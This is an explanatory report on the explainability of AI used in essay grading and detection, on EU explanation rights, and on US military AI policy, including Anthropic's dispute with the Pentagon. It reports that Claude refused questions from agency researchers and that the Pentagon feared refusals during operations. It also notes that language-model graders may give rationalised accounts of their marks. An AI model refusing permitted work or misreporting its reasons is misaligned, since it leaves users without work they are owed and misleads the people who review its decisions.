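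These calculations assume that every essay is either honest or AI-written. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested an intermediate case by having a language model improve the prose of 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After rewriting, Pangram flagged 64 per cent of these and 80 per cent of the abstracts from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent respectively.

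The detectors correctly identified that AI had changed the wording, but they couldn't show whose ideas the abstract contained. Some universities let students polish their prose with AI but not generate an essay with it, and either use can produce a high score. Karr and colleagues then put the AI-written texts through a "humanizer", a program designed to evade detectors, after which fewer than 4 per cent were still flagged. A student who openly relies on AI for polishing may therefore run a greater risk of being flagged than one who generates a whole essay and disguises it.

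The study probably overstates the risk for students who only correct their grammar, because the model was told to rewrite the prose and make it sound more human. Karr and colleagues recommend that universities use a detector, if at all, alongside drafts, revision histories, disclosures of AI use and the student's own explanation of the work, all of which the student can produce and argue about.

People suspect AI writing even without detectors. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. The officers' AUROC was 0.70, well below that of the commercial detectors. They also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers controlled for measured essay quality. The programme had not screened its applications with a detector, yet each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point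 drop in an applicant's chance of admission, after adjustment for hundreds of other characteristics. An applicant who was wrongly suspected would never find out or have a chance to respond.

### The Adelphi case

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay on Christianity and Islam. Newby, who is autistic, had worked on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. His professor gave it a zero and reported him for using AI. The detector Turnitin had rated the essay 100 per cent AI-generated, and the professor also thought it didn't sound like Newby or any other student, according to Newsday.

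Newby denied using AI and submitted results from two other detectors that had classified the essay as human-written. The university's academic integrity officer found against him and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have led to expulsion. The professor then emailed Newby, saying he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and encouraged him to object again. Newby appealed, but the same officer rejected the appeal.

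On 28 January 2026 a New York court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Judge Randy Sue Marber (2026) ruled that the professor's email had undermined his own accusation, that the university broke its own rules by not letting Newby bring an adviser, and that the officer had failed to consider the results from the other detectors. The judge also ruled that letting the officer who made the decision hear the appeal made the right to appeal meaningless.

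Like the Houston court, Marber addressed the procedure, not the software. She didn't decide whether Turnitin was accurate or who had written the essay. A university could satisfy her ruling by offering an independent appeal and still base its decision on a score that nobody can examine.

The ruling also shows how little detectors help to settle a dispute. Two programs supported Newby and one supported the university, but nobody could inspect the results to find out which was wrong. Counting the results would not have helped either, since some detectors flag almost nothing. The tutor could probably have given better evidence than the detectors about how Newby wrote the essay.

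His family spent a six-figure sum on legal costs, according to Newsday, and few students could afford that. His lawyer's firm now represents students across the United States who say their universities wrongly punished them for using AI, according to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, which cites *The Times*. The article adds that universities including Vanderbilt, Yale and Johns Hopkins have barred teachers from using detectors as evidence in accusations. Turnitin told Newsday that its product should not be an educator's only tool.

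Ofqual, England's exam regulator, relies more on teachers. Schools and exam boards proved 100 cases of AI plagiarism in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2025, according to LBC's *Pupils who use AI to complete coursework face 'life-altering' penalties, Ofqual says*. Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, called teachers' knowledge of their pupils the "most powerful weapon" against such cheating, since they can notice when coursework doesn't match a pupil's earlier work. But he expects AI use to become harder to detect.

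Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (18 November 2026) announces forthcoming proposals to change coursework in A-level history and English. Bauckham has suggested closer supervision, or linking coursework to a written or spoken exam. If pupils write under supervision, schools have much less need to work out afterwards who wrote an essay.

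### What automated graders respond to

Software has graded essays for decades. Older systems measure features that their designers chose, such as length, vocabulary and grammatical errors, and weight them so that the total matches the marks people gave sample essays. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. Its essays earned high marks from commercial grading software. A program that rewards long words and complex sentences will reward them in nonsense too, unless it also checks the meaning.

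Designers of older essay graders could at least see which features their programs rewarded. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Joanna Williamson that Ofqual published in January 2026, explains that newer graders are harder to understand.

| Type of grader | Can an expert fully follow how it produces a mark? | Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Possible sources of bias |
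| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program that weights chosen features | Yes | Yes | The human marks it learned from |
| Neural network trained on marked answers | No | Yes | The human marks it learned from |
| Language model trained further on marked answers | No | Not necessarily | Those marks and the model's earlier training data |
| Language model that only receives instructions | No | Not necessarily | The model's training data |

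Ofqual's rules require marks to take account of all the admissible evidence in an answer. Williamson points out that, without further investigation, an exam board couldn't tell whether an opaque grader had based its mark on only the first half. The board could test for this by replacing the second half of some answers with nonsense and checking whether the marks fell.

Asking a language model to justify its marks is not a substitute for such tests. Williamson cites a study of GPT-4 as a grader, which warned that the model's stated reasons might be rationalisations for marks that depended on biasing features. The hint experiments found the same problem in medical questions. It would be especially awkward in an appeal, because a pupil might rebut every stated reason without addressing what had actually lowered the mark.

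An automated grader can agree closely with human markers on average and still be unfair to one group of students. Suppose an exam board compares two graders with human markers on 100 essays, ten of which use a dialect of English. The first grader is wrong by one mark on 20 random essays. The second marks each dialect essay two marks too low and agrees with the human markers on the other 90. Both are wrong by an average of 0.2 marks per essay, but only the second consistently penalises students who write in the dialect. Williamson notes that such differences can arise if software is more sensitive than people to spelling and grammar, and that studies have found that AI marking performs differently across demographic groups.

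An exam board can check an automated grader for bias by comparing its marks on two versions of the same essay. The board could rewrite a dialect essay in standard English to test for dialect bias, add sentences that contribute nothing to test for length bias, or change only the pupil's name or background to test whether identity affects the mark. It would need to grade each version several times to allow for random variation in the marks.

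Isley and colleagues built a grader that is partly readable. A language model scored each admissions essay on seven qualities, including grammar, clarity and evidence of leadership, and a simple formula combined the scores. The researchers chose the formula's weights to match the admissions officers' ratings, and the combined scores had a correlation of 0.70 with those ratings. The correlation might be lower for new essays, since the researchers seem to have measured it on the same essays they used to set the weights.

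Anyone can see how much weight such a formula gives to grammar, but not why the model gave a particular essay a 3 for leadership. The scores also rose after ChatGPT's release, mostly for grammar, style and clarity. A grader that weights these qualities heavily will tend to reward students who let AI write for them.

### Making a neural grader easier to explain

Williamson describes several ways to reduce opacity. A developer could use only readable models, or train a neural network to predict concepts that people understand and then calculate the mark from those, much as Isley's grader does. Developers could also apply post-hoc methods such as SHAP to marks the system has already given. But Williamson cites assessment researchers who found that these methods could not yet explain AI marks satisfactorily.

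Ferrara and Qunbar, whom Williamson also cites, propose a less demanding standard. They would treat a grader as valid if a significant share of its features are explainable and relevant to the skill being tested, and if its marks are at least as accurate as human ones. This is achievable, but someone would have to decide how large a share is "significant", and any bias might come from the features that can't be explained.

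Probes could in principle examine that share. Researchers with white-box access could repeat the deletion test from the smoking example, this time deleting information about dialect from a grader's activations. Paired essays would reveal the same bias without that access, so probing would be most useful for finding where in the network the bias arises or for catching it in essays nobody had thought to pair.

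### Whether AI should award marks

Ofqual doesn't allow AI to be the only marker of a learner's work. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* traces the rule to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person" who judges a learner's attainment. Slides from Ofqual (2026) confirm that the rule covers coursework as well as exams.

The regulator also has practical objections. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls AI "nowhere near ready" for high-stakes marking and stresses that students must be able to challenge a mark. Bauckham told MPs in January that AI still makes mistakes and is hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Dyson's *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (2026) reports that he has also said AI could cut costs and increase accuracy in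 the qualifications system.

The best argument for AI marking is that human examiners are inconsistent, particularly on essays and other open tasks where answers vary widely. A pupil's mark can depend on which examiner marks the paper. A single system could apply one standard to the whole country, and Ofqual concedes in Tes that AI might seem well suited to this. Human judgement is also partly opaque, since researchers still dispute how examiners arrive at a mark.

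However, AI markers are hardest to test on the tasks where people disagree most. If one examiner gives an essay 12 and another gives it 16, a machine's mark of 14 might be the fairest of the three, or it might depend on the essay's length. An exam board would need several examiners to mark each test essay so that their quirks averaged out. That is expensive, but the board could spread the cost if it set similar tasks to similar pupils every year. Williamson likewise thinks AI marking is more viable for qualifications of this kind, and concludes that each one needs its own evidence.

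Having a person review AI marking doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Williamson cites a legal argument that AI is still the decision-maker if a person approves its marks without questioning them. People may also be worse at checking work than at doing it, especially when most of it is correct. If an examiner marks every paper afresh, the exam board saves little money.

Ofqual prefers having AI check human markers to having humans check AI. An examiner marks the essay, the software flags marks that look unusual, and a second examiner reviews them. A false alarm takes up some of the second examiner's time. If the software misses an error, the pupil is no worse off than under human marking alone. A pupil who appeals can still ask a person to justify the mark.

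## Explanation rights and high-risk rules in European law

Ofqual's rules cover only qualifications, but two European Union laws regulate AI across many sectors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people rights over the automated use of their personal data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the providers and deployers of AI systems, and most of these duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. One reason for the law, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, is that it is hard to tell whether a system treated someone unfairly if nobody can find out why it made a decision.

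### High-risk uses in health, education and security

A system is high-risk under the AI Act if its purpose is listed in Annex III or if it is all or part of certain regulated products, including medical devices. To qualify through a medical device, the AI must be the device itself or a safety component of it, and EU product law must require an outside body to assess the device. Software that reads X-rays would usually meet both conditions.

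Annex III covers systems that decide who gets into a school or university, evaluate what students have learned, or detect cheating in tests. An automated essay grader would therefore normally be high-risk. The status of an AI-text detector that a teacher runs on coursework is less clear, because the entry on cheating refers to tests. Annex III also covers emergency triage of patients, law enforcement, border control, some uses of biometrics, and critical infrastructure.

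A system stays on the high-risk list even if a person makes the final decision, according to the Commission's draft guidelines. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that these guidelines were still not final on 20 November. A provider can exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not one that profiles people by using their personal data to evaluate them. Most grading and admissions tools profile people in this way. Providers must also register the systems they exempt. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in 2025, but legislators kept it, according to Mondaq.

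The AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*), even if a private company uses them. *Recital 24*, part of the Act's introductory text, justifies the exclusion by citing the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and the role of international law in defence.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. The Act doesn't apply to a face-recognition system that an army uses only to guard its bases, but it does apply if the police use the same system to look for burglars. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to separate from public security, which is ordinary police work. A search for a suspected terrorist at a railway station could be either, and that classification determines whether the Act's transparency rules apply.

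### Who receives what

Four parts of the AI Act determine most of what people can learn about a high-risk system.

| Provision | Who receives the information | What would satisfy it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 13, instructions for use | The deployer, such as a hospital or university | Documents, with post-hoc explanations if the system offers them |
| Article 14, human oversight | The staff who oversee the system | Documents, with post-hoc explanations or written reasoning if these help staff to interpret the output |
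| Annex IV, technical documentation | Authorities and outside assessors | Documents |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | The person affected, who asks the deployer | A plain account of the decision, which could draw on documents or a post-hoc explanation |

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, how the provider measured that accuracy, and any known circumstances that could reduce it. They must also cover performance for particular groups of people "when appropriate", and the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable".

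These qualifications give providers a lot of discretion. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques as a way to meet several parts of Article 13. But if a network produces only a risk score, its provider could argue that a clear account of what the score means and how often it is wrong is enough to interpret it. A hospital might learn more from that account than from an unreliable heat map.

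Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border forces.

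A doctor can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong diagnosis, so awareness is a weak safeguard. In the US experiment with biased predictions, heat maps restored little of clinicians' lost accuracy. The law would be stricter if it required providers to show that overseers catch planted errors, like the wrong orders in the pharmacy example.

Annex IV has the most detailed list, requiring the provider to document the system's general logic, main design choices, what it is designed to optimise for, training data, test results and any potentially discriminatory effects. The entry on optimisation would have been useful for the US algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. However, this documentation goes to authorities and outside assessors, and a hospital has no right to it.

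Many systems can go on sale without an outsider reading the file. Independent assessors, which the Act calls notified bodies, check many medical devices, but biometric systems are the only Annex III use that currently involves them. The provider of an exam-grading system assesses its own compliance, so an authority might not read the file until someone complains.

Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer to explain a system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. A student could therefore ask a school to explain an AI grader's role in a failing mark, but a patient whose scan was misread by a medical device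 would have no such right unless the device also had a use listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage.

### Whether the law requires evidence from inside a model

None of these four provisions requires evidence about a model's internal computation. Annex IV comes closest, because the documentation must describe "the relevance of the different parameters". In machine learning, "parameters" usually means weights, but nobody can explain the relevance of billions of weights one by one. Providers will probably describe the most important inputs and settings instead, and they could complete all the documentation without measuring any activations.

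Some authorities can still demand to look inside AI systems. Under Annex VII of the AI Act, a notified body can inspect a trained model and its relevant parameters if all other reasonable ways of checking it have proved insufficient. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps this power for products such as medical devices. It also allows the AI Office, part of the Commission, to order access and explanations for the systems the Office supervises. These include most systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not medical devices.

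An inspector with this access could use probes or steering, but the Act doesn't specify what to look for or what result would be good enough. The power is also a last resort for notified bodies, which would first use documents and ordinary tests.

The amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. This gives companies that build on someone else's model more help than the FDA's proposal for voluntary "master files" would. Breaking the rule can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, according to Legal 500. "Technical access" could include access to the model's activations, but a supplier could also offer only an account for running tests.

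The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards written by European standards bodies. Providers who follow these standards are presumed to comply with the parts of the law they cover. One of the planned standards covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. Even if this standard recommended internal evidence, it could not make it compulsory, because Annex IV lets a provider describe another way of meeting the requirements. A standard could still have a large effect if it set out how to test whether an explanation matches the model, since most providers would rather follow a recognised method than defend their own.

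### The 2026 delay

The main high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to products such as medical devices a year later. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay covers the rules on classification, instructions, oversight and technical documentation.

The Commission had proposed the change on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Its version made the start of the rules depend on when standards and other support were ready. Parliament and the member states replaced this with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can now plan for a known deadline, but they may again reach it before the standards are ready.

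The regulation attributes the delay mainly to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act. Providers would have had to guess how to comply, with no authority to confirm whether they were right, and this would have raised their costs.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment does too little about it, because its changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. By contrast, *The Right to Explanation* (2025), written before the amendment, finds Article 86 innovative but structurally weak, especially on enforcement and accountability. From that point of view, the delay makes things worse, because students and suspects must wait another 16 months for systems that meet the Act's standards.

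The delay seems defensible for technical duties that depend on missing standards. It is harder to justify for basic facts such as a system's purpose and measured accuracy, which a provider should already know.

The high-risk rules won't apply to a system already on the market at the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. This exception covers every copy of a model, so a company could keep selling an old grading system after the deadline. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

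Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026 because it is in a different chapter from the delayed rules. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define these do not apply until December 2027. A student who asked for an explanation today might be told that no system is legally high-risk yet, and a court would have to settle the point.

### A credit score and the GDPR

Regardless of these dates, the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with serious effects on them is based solely on automated processing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must contain. Police investigations fall under a separate data protection law.

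The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, but the agency argued that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. The information it had given her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision.

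A court in Vienna asked an expert what CK would need. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to supply scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held instead that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show her which of her data the agency used. Its purpose is to let her challenge the decision, which she can't do properly without knowing the reasons for it.

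Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard, because CK might not be able to tell from either why she had been refused. The Court also ruled that a company must explain its process even if it is complicated. It suggested that the company could tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result. For example, CK might learn that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years.

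Trade secrets do not automatically defeat the right to an explanation. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the Court found it incompatible with the GDPR.

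The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A plausible explanation based on CK's finances would not be enough if the agency had rejected her for another reason. A language model's account of its own decision could fail this test, since such accounts often leave out what changed the answer. But the Court did not require evidence from inside the system, and a company can show how different data would change a result by running the system again with that data.

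### A university rejection by a neural network

Suppose Lena applies to a private university in the EU. A neural network scores each applicant out of 100, and the university automatically rejects everyone below 70. Lena scores 66. The European Commission lists automated admissions systems as an example of high-risk use, and the GDPR also applies because no person took part in the decision.

To explain the result to Lena, the university could change one detail of her application at a time and run the network again to see whether the result changed. Sending her the network's weights, or writing that the university had "considered all relevant factors", would not satisfy the GDPR.

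| Change to Lena's application | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66 | Rejected |
| One grade higher in mathematics | 68 | Rejected |
| Ten more marks in the entrance test | 71 | Admitted |
| A school with average past results | 73 | Admitted |
| A different home address | 66 | Rejected |

The university could then tell Lena that the network had used her grades, her test result and her school's past results, and that either ten more test marks or a school with average results would have been enough. She could understand this without knowing anything about neural networks. The explanation would also give her a reason to object, because she has no control over earlier pupils' results.

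An incomplete explanation could be true and still mislead Lena. If the university mentioned only the entrance test, she would probably blame herself and drop the matter. Leaving out the school would conflict with the Court's requirement that people learn which of their data a system used, but Lena would have no way of noticing the omission, whereas CK knew that her explanation contradicted the result.

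The company that sold the network might object that these experiments reveal a trade secret. Under the Court's ruling, the university would have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide what Lena could see. The judge in Houston had no such procedure. If Lena's place depended on her rank among all applicants, the authority could also examine the other applicants' scores without showing them to her.

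Suppose an admissions officer signs each rejection. If the officer reconsiders the applications, the decision is no longer solely automated, and Lena may lose her GDPR right to an explanation. If the officer merely approves the scores, she probably keeps it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision when the company that receives it relies heavily on it.

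Article 86 could fill the gap, because it also covers decisions people make based on a system's output. The introductory text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* describes these as decisions based "mainly" on the output, so Lena might have no right to an explanation if the officer gave the score little weight. She might also have no such right under the exception for older systems if the university had bought the network before December 2027 and never changed it significantly.

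The authority has the best chance of finding out whether the university's explanation is true. The GDPR entitles it to all the information it needs for its work, which could include the network's weights. Researchers could use the weights to look for signs that the network infers something it was never given, such as an applicant's ethnic origin. The authority could start on Lena's complaint by repeating the five runs in the table, which requires only permission to use the network.

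## What the US military asks of AI it cannot fully explain

The EU's AI Act leaves purely military systems to national governments, so armed forces largely set their own standards. Since 2020, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War) has expected its staff to understand the AI they use. In 2026, its leaders have focused more on speed, testing and control.

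### The rules for weapons

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it is developed and operated, and that its data sources, design procedures and documentation can be audited.

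The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, applies these principles to weapons. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has chosen. Both must use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

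The directive's requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because staff must be able to explain the technology but the weapon doesn't have to generate explanations. The directive doesn't define "relevant personnel" or specify what counts as an explanation. If a drone uses a neural network to recognise tanks, an engineer could describe the training images, the test results and the conditions in which the network fails, such as fog, without knowing why it once mistook a tractor for a tank. The Pentagon could plausibly accept this as an explanation of the technology.

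The drone's operator would learn less. The directive requires "transparent feedback on system status" and controls that trained operators can readily understand. The screen would have to show that the drone had locked on to a target, but not which details of the target made it do so.

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it, unless it qualifies for an exception, such as the one for defending a ship against a sudden missile attack. They check the testing, legal review and operator training, among other things. Neither of their checklists mentions explainability, which is covered only by a general requirement to follow the ethical principles. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

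The directive doesn't apply to software that isn't part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that lethal decisions are moving into the software that combines sensor data and assigns targets. It recommends that the directive treat such software as a weapon if it can select and engage targets by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions instead. The scope matters for transparency because a program that only recommends targets might be exempt from the explainability requirement, even if the commander nearly always follows its advice.

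### What changed in 2026

In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) accepts less certainty in return for speed. It argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It asks for the latest commercial models to reach the military within 30 days of their public release, and it creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy, so the board could in principle waive its explainability requirement.

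Defense One (2026) counted "responsible AI" among the "blockers" that the strategy is meant to remove. The strategy's own list of blockers includes testing, certification and contracting, but not the ethical principles. The strategy doesn't repeal those principles, but it requires officials to align all existing AI guidance with the new approach. The word "interpretable" appears once in the strategy, in the description of a project on deterrence.

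In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required national security agencies to use AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The public text doesn't require AI to be traceable or explainable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior", which developers could do through ordinary training without being able to interpret any of its activations. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system.

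The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. No new version seems to be public. In November, *'A moral red line'*, a report by Rabechault and Zamora for the news agency AFP, still described the US position in the directive's existing terms, as "appropriate levels" of human judgement. The 2020 principle and the 2023 requirement therefore appear to stand, but the Pentagon could weaken either when it completes the update.

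Traceability is better established in record-keeping. Pentagon guidance that took effect in September requires teams that use AI to write software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. If a program fails, investigators can find out which model wrote the faulty part, but not why it wrote it that way.

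### DARPA's experiments with explanations

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the aim was to help users understand AI, trust it appropriately and manage it effectively.

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes two kinds of explainable systems that research teams built. One kind classifies data for intelligence analysts. The other uses reinforcement learning to control autonomous vehicles or agents in simulated missions. The agency planned to finish with a software toolkit that others could use to build explainable systems.

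In an early presentation, Gunning, a DARPA programme manager, proposed several ways to measure whether an explanation worked. Users would rate its clarity and usefulness. Researchers would test whether users could predict what the system would do, whether they made better decisions, and whether they knew when to trust it. An explanation can score well on one measure and poorly on another. For example, an analyst might find an explanation clear and satisfying but still be unable to predict when the system will mistake a school bus for a lorry.

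By July 2021 about 12,700 people had taken part in the programme's user studies, 1,900 of them under supervision, according to DARPA slides published by the National Academies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for users to need help. Gunning and colleagues also concluded that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, but that the effort of interpreting them could make users perform worse.

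*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes one of the experiments, in which players completed a custom mission in the strategy game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations of its behaviour. The researchers had designed the mission so that the AI was useful in some situations and poor in others. After the explanations, players were better at recognising when the AI was useful and when it was poor, and they performed better with it. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without the explanations.

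The result is encouraging, but it comes from the team that built the explanations, and a game has clearer rules than a battlefield. Practice may also have contributed if everyone completed the stages in the same order. However, the survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes studies in which explanations didn't significantly improve non-experts' performance. In one of them, explanations helped no more than a simple confidence score. The survey also cites a review that found inconsistent results across such studies.

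The type of explanation may account for some of the difference. The StarCraft players learned the helper's general strengths and weaknesses, whereas the clinicians who saw heat maps from a biased model had to judge one prediction at a time. Soldiers could learn a system's weaknesses during training, when they have time to ask questions and see it fail repeatedly. Such training would also fit the directive's requirement that operators understand a weapon's limitations before they use it.

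### The AI Action Plan and its research programme

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 focused more on what happens inside a model than on what its users see. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, and so makes advanced AI difficult to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake.

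The plan recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control of AI systems and their resistance to deliberate attacks. The agency would work with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI models. It also recommended making these subjects a priority in the national research strategy and inviting academics to test AI systems for transparency and security flaws.

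The main defence orders of 2026, the Pentagon's January strategy and NSPM-11, neither name the DARPA-led programme nor assign it a budget. The strategy cites the Action Plan but doesn't mention its interpretability measures. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability if Congress provides the money. Research on model internals could contribute to all four, but an agency could also comply by paying for better tests.

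The Pentagon has made a much clearer financial commitment to autonomy. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS. Much of the request is presumably for equipment, so it isn't directly comparable with a research budget. Still, if the Pentagon buys autonomous systems on that scale before the research produces results, it will have to rely on other evidence that they are safe.

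### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses, but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The January strategy had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts.

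Anthropic gave different reasons for its two objections. In a public statement in February, Amodei argued that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence. He objected to mass surveillance of Americans because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, and he thought the law had not kept up with what AI made possible.

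Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was still defending this position in November. He said Anthropic's terms prevented the military from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two Anthropic has described, so the two sides also disagree about what the terms ruled out.

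In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label bars a company's products from the department's contracts, and the government normally reserves it for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts.

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, overturned one designation. She found that the government had acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic and had violated the company's right to free speech. The Pentagon may still choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but it may not punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

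A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The rulings differ partly because the courts applied different laws. The law in the California case is about the risk of sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Washington judges also saw the Pentagon's motive differently, concluding that it had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety.

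Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, the court had still not decided. Morse expected the court to grant a rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

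The department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Michael gave a narrower answer in November, saying the military wasn't using Claude for war or supply chain activities, or for the purposes Anthropic refused to support.

### Which parts of the dispute are about understanding AI

Better knowledge of how Claude works could help with only one of the three disagreements.

| Question | Anthropic's position | The Pentagon's position | What could help to settle it |
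| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the model reliable enough? | Not for weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves | Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation | Tests, and perhaps evidence from inside the model |
| Is the law a sufficient limit? | No, because it hasn't caught up with AI surveillance | Yes, any lawful use should be allowed | Legislation and court rulings |
| Who sets the rules? | A supplier may refuse to support certain uses | Only the Pentagon decides how to use its tools | Contracts, courts and elections |

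Anthropic and the Pentagon both argue from reliability. Anthropic worries that a model will attack the wrong target, while the Pentagon worries that it will do nothing when soldiers depend on it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed in court that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had called a possible operation a breach of its terms.

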